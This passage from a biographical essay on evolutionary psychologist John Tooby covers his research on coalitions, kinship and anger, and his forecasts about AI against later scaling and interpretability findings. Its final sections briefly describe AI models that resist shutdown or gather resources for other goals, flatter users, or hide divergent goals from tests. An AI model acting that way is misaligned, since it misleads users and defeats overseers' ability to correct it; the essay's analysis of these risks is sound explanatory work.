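Chagnon's critics had objections that did not depend on Tierney. The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins resigned from the National Academy of Sciences over Chagnon's election to it, as Savage Minds' *Sahlins resigns from NAS as Chagnon enters* (2013) reported. His main scientific target was a 1988 paper in which Chagnon found that Yanomamö men who had killed had more than twice as many wives and three times as many children as other men.

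Sahlins argued that the Yanomamö also give the ritual status of killer to men who practise death magic or shoot arrows into an enemy who is already dead, and that a man's recorded children may not be his own. His most serious objection seems to be that Chagnon left out dead fathers. Killers are targets for revenge, so Chagnon's figures could miss those who had themselves been killed. Sahlins also said that Chagnon had not allowed for age, but this is less fair, because the 1988 paper did compare men of similar ages.

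The Yanomamö spokesman Davi Kopenawa has accused Chagnon of teaching students false things about his people. Survival International, which campaigns for tribal peoples, argues that Chagnon's portrait of the Yanomamö as fierce influenced Brazil's military government when it refused to mark out their territory in the 1970s. It is hard to know whether that government would have acted differently without Chagnon's book. Tooby showed that Tierney was an unreliable accuser, but this does not settle whether Chagnon's data were sound or what effect his writing had.

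### Race as a sign of alliance

During the anthropologists' dispute over Chagnon, Tooby was studying how people work out who is allied with whom, a subject he returned to in a later essay. Psychologists had found that people automatically notice the race, sex and age of anyone they meet. An evolved program for noticing sex or age makes sense, but one for race does not, because our ancestors would hardly ever have met anyone of another race. Scientific American quoted the researchers as saying that ancestral hunter-gatherers travelled on foot and that moves of more than 40 miles would have been rare.

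In *Can race be erased?* (2001), Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides proposed that people notice race as a by-product of a mental program for tracking alliances. In a society where race predicts who sides with whom, the program uses skin colour as a clue. If so, people should rely on race less when they have better clues to alliances.

They tested this with a memory task that hid its purpose. Participants saw photographs of eight young men, each paired with remarks from a quarrel between two basketball teams. Each team had two black and two white players. Participants then had to remember who had said what, and the researchers used their mistakes to infer how they had sorted the speakers. Someone who has sorted them by race will tend to confuse one white speaker with another. Of the seven possible wrong answers, three share the correct speaker's race and four do not, so the researchers corrected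 for this difference.

When all the players wore the same colour and only their words showed which team they were on, participants sorted them strongly by race. When shirt colour also marked the teams, participants sorted them much more by team and less by race. Less than four minutes of seeing the shirt colours was enough to produce this change, despite the participants' lifetime of experience with race.

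Earlier researchers had found it easy to reduce stereotyping, which means applying beliefs about a group to one of its members. According to *The correct way to test the hypothesis* (2021), this was the first time anyone had reduced the sorting itself.

In *The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin*, Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby (2014) dressed all the speakers in identical grey shirts, which largely answered the possible objection that bright shirts simply drew attention away from faces. The speakers belonged to charity groups, and only their comments showed who was cooperating with whom. Sorting by race fell by almost half when the speakers were men and disappeared when they were women. As the theory predicts, cues of alliance did not reduce sorting by sex.

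Outside the group, Johnson and Cesario repeated the 2001 experiment and did not find a reliable effect, although their results leaned in the expected direction. *Can race really be erased?* described this as the only direct replication its authors knew of apart from one in the original paper. The 2014 result makes it likely that the effect is real, but most of the evidence comes from the people who proposed the theory. Memory errors also show only how people sort others, and someone who briefly stops sorting by race in a laboratory may still discriminate outside it.

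### How people recognise their siblings

In 1990 Tooby and Cosmides had used the kibbutz to argue that people treat those they grew up with as kin. In 2007 Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides published a more precise version of the idea in *Nature*. They proposed that the mind uses cues to estimate how closely related another person is, and that this one estimate controls both how much someone will do for a sibling and how strongly the thought of sex with that sibling repels them.

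They expected two cues to matter. An older child can see its mother caring for a newborn, which is strong evidence that the baby is a sibling. A younger child could not have seen its mother nurse the older one, so it has to rely on how long the two live together while growing up.

The researchers asked about 600 people about their families, how many favours they had recently done for a sibling, whether they would donate a kidney to that sibling, and how disgusting they found the idea of sex with that sibling. Living together for more years was associated with more generosity and more disgust among people who had not seen their mother care for the sibling as a baby, but made little difference among those who had. These cues mattered more than people's conscious beliefs, and had similar effects even on those who knew that a brother or sister was adopted or a step-sibling.

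A simple theory that closeness grows with time cannot easily explain why time stops mattering for older siblings who saw the baby with their mother. It also doesn't obviously explain why generosity and sexual disgust follow the same pattern. But the study relied on people's reports about themselves, and the researchers could not assign children to families. Parents may also treat first-born children differently in ways that affect both outcomes. In 2016, Sznycer, Lieberman and two colleagues found the same pattern for generosity in samples that included people from Argentina, Belgium and Dominica.

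The sociologists Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai challenged the kibbutz evidence in 2009. They interviewed 60 people who had grown up in kibbutzim and reported that attraction between childhood companions was fairly common, while outright aversion was rare. Lieberman and Thalma Lobel responded in 2012 with a survey of people raised in the same way. Those who had lived together longer felt more aversion to sex with one another and were more generous to one another. Both findings could be true if living together gradually lowers attraction without removing it. The kibbutz evidence would then still support Tooby and Cosmides, but less strongly than they suggested in 1990.

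### Anger and the weight people give one another

Kinship is only one reason to care about someone. Tooby, Cosmides and their students proposed that people's minds keep a number for each person they know, the welfare trade-off ratio, which is the weight they give that person's welfare compared with their own. If Ann gives Bob's welfare half the weight of her own, his getting $10 is worth $5 to her, so she will give up $4 for it but not $6.

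The same number determines how willing Ann is to harm Bob. If she takes a benefit *b* at a cost *c* to him, she must be giving him a weight of less than *b*/*c*. If she takes $4 and it costs him $5, her weight for him could be anything below 0.8. If it costs him $40, the weight must be below 0.1. Bob can therefore learn from her behaviour how little she values him.

Sell, Tooby and Cosmides argued that anger is an evolved program for getting others to give more weight to one's interests. In their account, anger starts when someone's behaviour shows that they give those interests too little weight, and it drives the angry person to bargain by threatening to do harm or to stop cooperating. This explains why an apology can end anger even when it repairs none of the damage, since the offender is in effect promising to give the victim's interests more weight in future.

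The theory makes some non-obvious predictions. For the same loss, people should be angrier if the offender gained only a little, because *b*/*c* is then smaller. They should be less angry if the offender did not know whom the act would hurt, because the act is then not evidence of how the offender values them. Sell and colleagues reported in 2017 that people's judgements fitted these predictions in six populations, including the Shuar of Ecuador.

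People with more bargaining power should also get angry more readily and expect better treatment. In 2009 Sell, Tooby and Cosmides measured how much weight men could lift and found that stronger men reported getting angry more easily and winning more conflicts. Women who considered themselves attractive gave similar answers, which the researchers attributed to the benefits such women could offer or withhold. This evidence is weaker, because strong men might have learned that anger works for them. The findings about the offender's gain and knowledge are more specific, but someone might reason the same way without a dedicated program, by asking what an act shows about the person who did it.

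The group extended the idea to other emotions, treating guilt as a program that raises the weight a person gives to someone they have undervalued, and shame as a defence against being valued less by others. In 2018 Sznycer, Tooby, Cosmides and colleagues reported that people in 15 small-scale societies expected to feel more shame about an act the more it would lower the community's opinion of someone who did it.

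### Honours, death and tributes

Tooby won a Presidential Young Investigator Award from the National Science Foundation in 1991 and held a Guggenheim fellowship in 1999–2000. He and Cosmides received the Human Behavior and Evolution Society's lifetime career award in Vancouver on 2 July 2016, as UC Santa Barbara (2016) announced at the time. The Institut Jean Nicod's *Conférences et Prix Jean-Nicod 2020* dates the award to 2013, apparently by mistake.

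They also shared the 2020 Jean Nicod Prize, a French award in the philosophy of mind and cognitive science. The pandemic moved the ceremony online and delayed the lectures until September 2021, when each of them gave two in Paris. In his opening lecture Tooby returned to the question about order in living things that he had brought from physics as a young man.

Tooby died on 10 November 2023 according to UC Santa Barbara, or 9 November according to Edge. Pinker, who led the memorial service on 3 December, wrote in Nautilus that he could barely distinguish Tooby's thinking from his own. He recalled that Tooby had put aside his own deadlines to advise him on a draft of *How the Mind Works*.

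Kurzban called Tooby one of the greatest social scientists of the age, but also remembered that he mumbled his lectures and could not keep them to time. Kurzban blamed misunderstanding, sometimes wilful, for much of the hostility to Tooby's work. That may be true of some critics, but others, such as Sperber and Fodor, understood the cheat-detection theory well and still had serious objections to it. These tributes come from friends and are better evidence of what Tooby was like to work with than of whether his theories were right.

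Tooby's May 2023 curriculum vitae still listed a revised edition of *The Adapted Mind* as in press and a general book with Cosmides, *Universal Minds*, as forthcoming. Cosmides continues to co-direct the center. Michael Barlev, a former student at the center, wrote "Rational Reasons for Irrational Beliefs" with Steven Neuberg. The paper earned Barlev the Human Behavior and Evolution Society's 2026 award for research on adaptations, named after Symons.

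## Public essays and views on artificial intelligence

Most of Tooby's writing for general readers appeared on Edge, an online magazine that the literary agent John Brockman started in 1997. Each year Edge asked scientists and other thinkers one broad question and published their replies. Tooby answered every year from 2009 to 2017.

Tooby's essays cover a wide range of subjects. In 2014, asked which scientific ideas should be retired, he nominated "learning" and "culture". He thought each word lumped together unlike things, so that a science of culture made about as much sense as a science of white things, covering eggshells, clouds and bones. Two years later, he began an essay by saying that he would have died early without modern technology. The essays people are most likely to read now are about political tribes and artificial intelligence.

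### Why groups hold strange beliefs

In a 2013 essay, which Edge excerpted after his death, Tooby wrote that accurate beliefs help people act successfully, while shared beliefs help them get on with others. He thought the social function mattered more when beliefs were rarely tested and the social rewards were large. He expected physics and chip design to stay close to reality, and the social sciences and climatology to do less well. Climatology is an odd choice, because climatologists can check their forecasts against measured temperatures every year.

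Tooby (2017), in *Coalitional Instincts*, turned this into a theory of group membership. He defined a coalition as a set of people that its members or others treat as a single agent with joint interests. In his first example, elephant seals, a dominant male keeps other males from mating. The second- and third-ranked males could beat him together, but they cannot coordinate. He argued that human ancestors who could coordinate gained enormously, and that everyone alive descends from them. Someone without a coalition was at everyone else's mercy, so the urge to belong comes before any opinion about what the group should do.

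Tooby argued that to be welcome in a group, people have to show that they favour it over its rivals. Strange or exaggerated statements show this better than true and useful ones, which any honest person might make, because hardly anyone outside the group would have a reason to say them. His examples include religious doctrines, conspiracy theories and alarmism. He used similar reasoning to explain why moral causes lose their appeal once everyone agrees with them. Condemning slavery, for example, no longer embarrasses a political rival, so few people campaign against the slavery that remains.

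Tooby argued that when a factual claim unites a group, anyone who questions it seems disloyal and risks losing friends and job offers, however good the evidence. A party united by a supernatural belief, by contrast, can change its mind about economics without anyone seeming disloyal. He concluded that forming coalitions around scientific questions is disastrous, and that scientists have a duty to make the best case they can for theories they reject.

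The experiments on race and alliance support one part of Tooby's argument, that people quickly and automatically track who sides with whom. They did not test whether loyalty stops scientists from changing their minds, and Tooby offered no data on that. Scientists have sometimes changed their minds quickly across a whole field. Most geologists, for example, accepted that continents move within about a decade after evidence from the sea floor emerged in the 1960s. Tooby could answer that geologists had not built their identity on fixed continents, but testing that answer would require a way to identify a coalition before seeing whether it resists evidence. The theory also applies to evolutionary psychologists, who are united by factual claims about the mind and often attacked by outsiders, though Tooby took his examples from elsewhere.

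Tooby kept working on the subject. His curriculum vitae lists a 2018 talk called "Orwell meets Darwin" and a 2021 chapter, written with Michael Bang Petersen and Mathias Osmundsen, on the uses of falsehood in conflict.

### Forecasts about AI in 2009 and 2010

Edge's 2009 question was what would change everything. In *The Great Pivot*, Tooby (2009) discussed the most popular candidate, an all-purpose artificial intelligence that might even improve itself at an accelerating rate. He predicted that it would remain elusive for the foreseeable future. The essay appeared under his name, but it uses "we," and his curriculum vitae credits Cosmides as co-author.

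Tooby and Cosmides thought AI researchers were wrong to assume that the best methods of reasoning are those that work on any content. A method that has to work on everything cannot use the shortcuts that a specialised one can, such as judging depth by comparing the views from two positions. They had made the same argument in 1992 against the idea of a general-purpose mind.

Tooby and Cosmides proposed building many narrow programs, which they called "artificial idiot savants", and connecting them into a mosaic. Engineers could add copies of the evolved programs that psychologists discovered in people. These copies would also have a practical use, because a machine would need accurate models of the programs in a person's head to understand what that person means by a question or wants from a request. They also imagined an AI tutor so absorbing that a student could master physics in four months.

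In August 2010 they presented the argument at the Singularity Summit, a conference run by the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a nonprofit concerned with the prospects and risks of advanced AI. In the title of their talk, they asked whether discovering the design principles of natural intelligence could "unleash breakthroughs in artificial intelligence". Tooby also joined a panel on narrow and general intelligence with Ben Goertzel, who worked on general AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, and Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind that year.

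An early list of recordings on the forum LessWrong, *some singularity summit 2010 videos now up*, includes the panel but not Tooby's talk, so the talk's title and the Edge essays are the best guide to what he and Cosmides argued there. The list also includes a talk by Legg's co-founder, Demis Hassabis, who planned to build general AI by combining neuroscience with machine learning. Hassabis and Tooby both looked to natural intelligence for help but drew nearly opposite conclusions about what to build.

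### The iron law of intelligence

In 2015 Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think, and 192 people replied. Tooby (2015) began his reply, *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, by comparing a parent with a child. The parent seems to know everything the child knows and more, which makes intelligence look like a single substance that beings have in different amounts. Researchers who believe this will try to increase intelligence by adding neurons or transistors.

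Tooby called this a delusion. His iron law of intelligence holds that a program that makes its owner intelligent about one thing makes it stupid about others. He concluded that there can be no master algorithm for general intelligence, and that intelligence will not simply appear when computers get big enough.

His reason is that the universe is vastly larger than any brain, so a brain has to compress what it takes in, and good compression discards nearly everything. A program that keeps what matters for reading faces will have discarded much of what matters for judging distances. Minds become more capable by combining programs with different weaknesses, which leaves fewer problems that all of the programs handle badly, though some always remain.

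Combining the programs is difficult because the system has to determine when each one helps and when it does harm, translate between their formats, and decide which takes priority. Tooby had experienced the last problem halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, when his terror of falling competed with his need to reach safety.

Mathematicians have proved that no learning method does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. This result, called the no-free-lunch theorem, resembles the iron law. For example, the rule that tomorrow's weather will be like today's works where weather persists and fails where it alternates. Over all conceivable sequences of wet and dry days, it does no better than a coin toss. But real weather tends to persist, so the rule is useful, and it fails mostly in climates that don't exist. Similarly, a method could be good at nearly everything people care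 about without violating the theorem if real problems had enough in common, but Tooby thought they had very little in common.

### How the forecast about scale has fared

The evidence has gone against Tooby on this point. Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, then reward it for good answers and completed tasks. They use much the same method whatever the subject, and they don't give the model separate programs for geometry, gossip and grammar. This approach is very close to the one Tooby said would fail. With more computing power and data, and many technical improvements, it has produced models that prove difficult theorems, write software and discuss almost anything.

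Protein design is a useful test of general-purpose AI models because good specialised programs already existed. In November 2026 the AI company OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design proteins using reasoning and code. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, compares the results with those of RFdiffusion, a program built for protein design. On a computer benchmark, 43.7% of designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2, an earlier model, scored slightly below RFdiffusion.

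The laboratory results were more mixed. GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to bind five targets, and 35 of the 322 designs (10.9%) did so. RFdiffusion's original paper reported 19%, but the comparison is rough because the experiments were separate. Specialised models also supplied the amino-acid sequences for GPT-6.2's designs and chose which designs to test. The general model has therefore caught up with a specialised one on some of the tasks the latter was built for, but it still works alongside specialised models in a way that Tooby would have recognised.

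If a gain in one area makes a program stupider in others, as Tooby's iron law holds, a model that improves at mathematics should get worse at something else. Newer and larger models have mostly improved at nearly everything, though at different speeds. A defender of Tooby could reply that today's models are very uneven, and that a model that proves a theorem may bungle a routine office task, but the iron law predicts actual losses as well as unevenness.

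A better defence comes from looking inside the networks. A neural network contains many simple units called neurons that each turn a set of input numbers into one output. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for their long-held belief that single neurons mix unrelated things. The most famous such neuron, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata blames the mixtures mainly on flaws in early network designs and on weak tools. Almost no neurons in the last layer of one early image model were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary design improvements, with no change in size or training data. Cammarata calls the general claim a working hypothesis.

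Other researchers have found supporting evidence in language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed that a model's neurons give as sparse a description of its workings as features extracted by training a second network. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a model that divides many of its neurons into groups, called experts, and uses only some groups at a time. When they switched off all but the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the active groups, the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%.

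If these researchers are right, a general training method produces networks full of specialised parts. Natural selection is also a general process with specialised products, and it works in the same way on eyes, livers and fears. Tooby spent decades telling colleagues not to confuse the process of selection with its products. By that distinction, he may have been partly right about what intelligence consists of but wrong to think that engineers would find no general process for making it.

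However, these parts differ from the ones Tooby had in mind. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that adds the name "John" both when the subject is John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is specialised in a sense, since the paper reports that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. But a neuron that supplies a name to any subject is very different from a domain-specific mechanism for detecting cheats.

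Language models also use many neurons together. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each piece of text. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest (21.5% against 37.9%), but about twenty times as many in total. That makes it harder to regard any small set of neurons as a self-contained program.

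The 2009 claim about understanding people has held up better. To carry out a request, a model needs some understanding of what people want, and current models clearly have a good deal of it. But they learned this from human writing and feedback, without anyone first mapping the evolved programs and copying them into the models.

### The warning about motivation

Tooby ended the 2015 essay by discussing whether AIs are dangerous. He called animals MICTAs, motivated intelligences capable of taking action, but thought the AIs of the time were not. In his view, their motives were trivial and unconnected to a broad picture of the world, and they could take only a narrow range of actions, such as running a refinery or turning a furnace on and off. He compared them to Buddhas, brilliant teachers without desires.

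He wrote that turning them into MICTAs "would be insane", because people already struggle with one another's conflicting demands. He thought the foreseeable danger came from humans whose evolved programs for dominance had taken over, and who were acquiring ever better tools, including computers, for winning conflicts by destruction.

This was a fair description of AI in 2015, but it no longer fits. A user can now give an AI agent a goal and leave it to work for hours, writing and running programs, searching the web and trying another approach when one fails. The model behind it represents much of the world, though imperfectly. Nobody knows whether an agent feels anything like desire, and Tooby's phrase "seething with desire" is surely too strong. But an agent that keeps working toward a goal and finds ways round obstacles behaves like a motivated system, and that behaviour is what matters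 for safety.

Tooby's mistake about scale does not count against this warning, because he was forecasting what engineers could build and warning about what they should build. If anything, it makes the warning more urgent. His reassurance about AI depended on AIs not being MICTAs, and companies have since worked hard to make them more like MICTAs. By his own reasoning, AIs are now a foreseeable danger too.

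Tooby was also calm about AI because he thought people project primate struggles for dominance onto machines that never evolved to compete for rank. This is a good argument against assuming that an AI will seek power for its own sake. It does not cover an AI that gathers resources or resists shutdown because doing so helps with some other goal, which is what AI safety researchers usually worry about. Language models also learn from human writing, which is full of struggles for dominance, so they may be more prone to such behaviour than a furnace controller is. Ambitious humans also remain a danger, since a capable AI agent gives them a more powerful tool.

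Tooby lived for almost a year after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but there are no known comments by him on language models. His curriculum vitae of May 2023 lists no paper or talk with language models in the title. He may have discussed them in conversation or in interviews.

### Influence on AI safety writers

Tooby influenced AI safety mainly through his academic work with Cosmides, starting well before his Edge essays on AI. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) took their Integrated Causal Model as a starting point. He quoted their remark that studying organisms is more like reverse engineering than like physics, and complained that blank-slate ideas from the Standard Social Science Model had entered AI. He also said that researchers suffered from "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence.

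Yudkowsky also borrowed the argument that complex adaptations must be nearly universal in a species. He saw the mind as a system of many interdependent parts and described it at five levels, from code up through the senses, concepts and thoughts to deliberation.

Yudkowsky did not think that standalone methods such as neural networks could substitute for such a system, so the success of general training counts against him as well as Tooby. But while human ancestors had many complex specialised abilities before they had general intelligence, he thought that a successful AI project would more likely start with a crude general intelligence and use it to build the rest. That was closer to what happened than Tooby's mosaic of savants.

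Yudkowsky and other AI safety writers later emphasised the idea that organisms are adaptation-executers. Selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet people use contraception. Similarly, developers adjust a network until it scores well in training, but it may acquire goals that merely correlated with high scores in that setting. In new conditions, it might competently pursue something nobody intended. For example, a model rewarded for answers people liked might learn to please people, and would then flatter them when they needed the truth.

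Yudkowsky had already given grounds for an objection in 2002, when he called evolution "a useful inspiration but a dangerous template". Human designers have foresight, which evolution lacks. They can notice that a model flatters people, change the rewards, and test it again in new situations. Natural selection has no equivalent, so a trained system need not drift as far from its makers' aims as humans have drifted from maximising their offspring.

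The objection is serious, but it has lost some force since 2002. Yudkowsky was then imagining an AI that people would design part by part. Developers now design the training, and the parts emerge from a very long series of small automatic adjustments, which is more like selection than engineering. Testing helps, but two models with different goals may give the same answers in every test. To tell them apart, developers would need to interpret the networks themselves, so it matters whether Cammarata is right about neurons.
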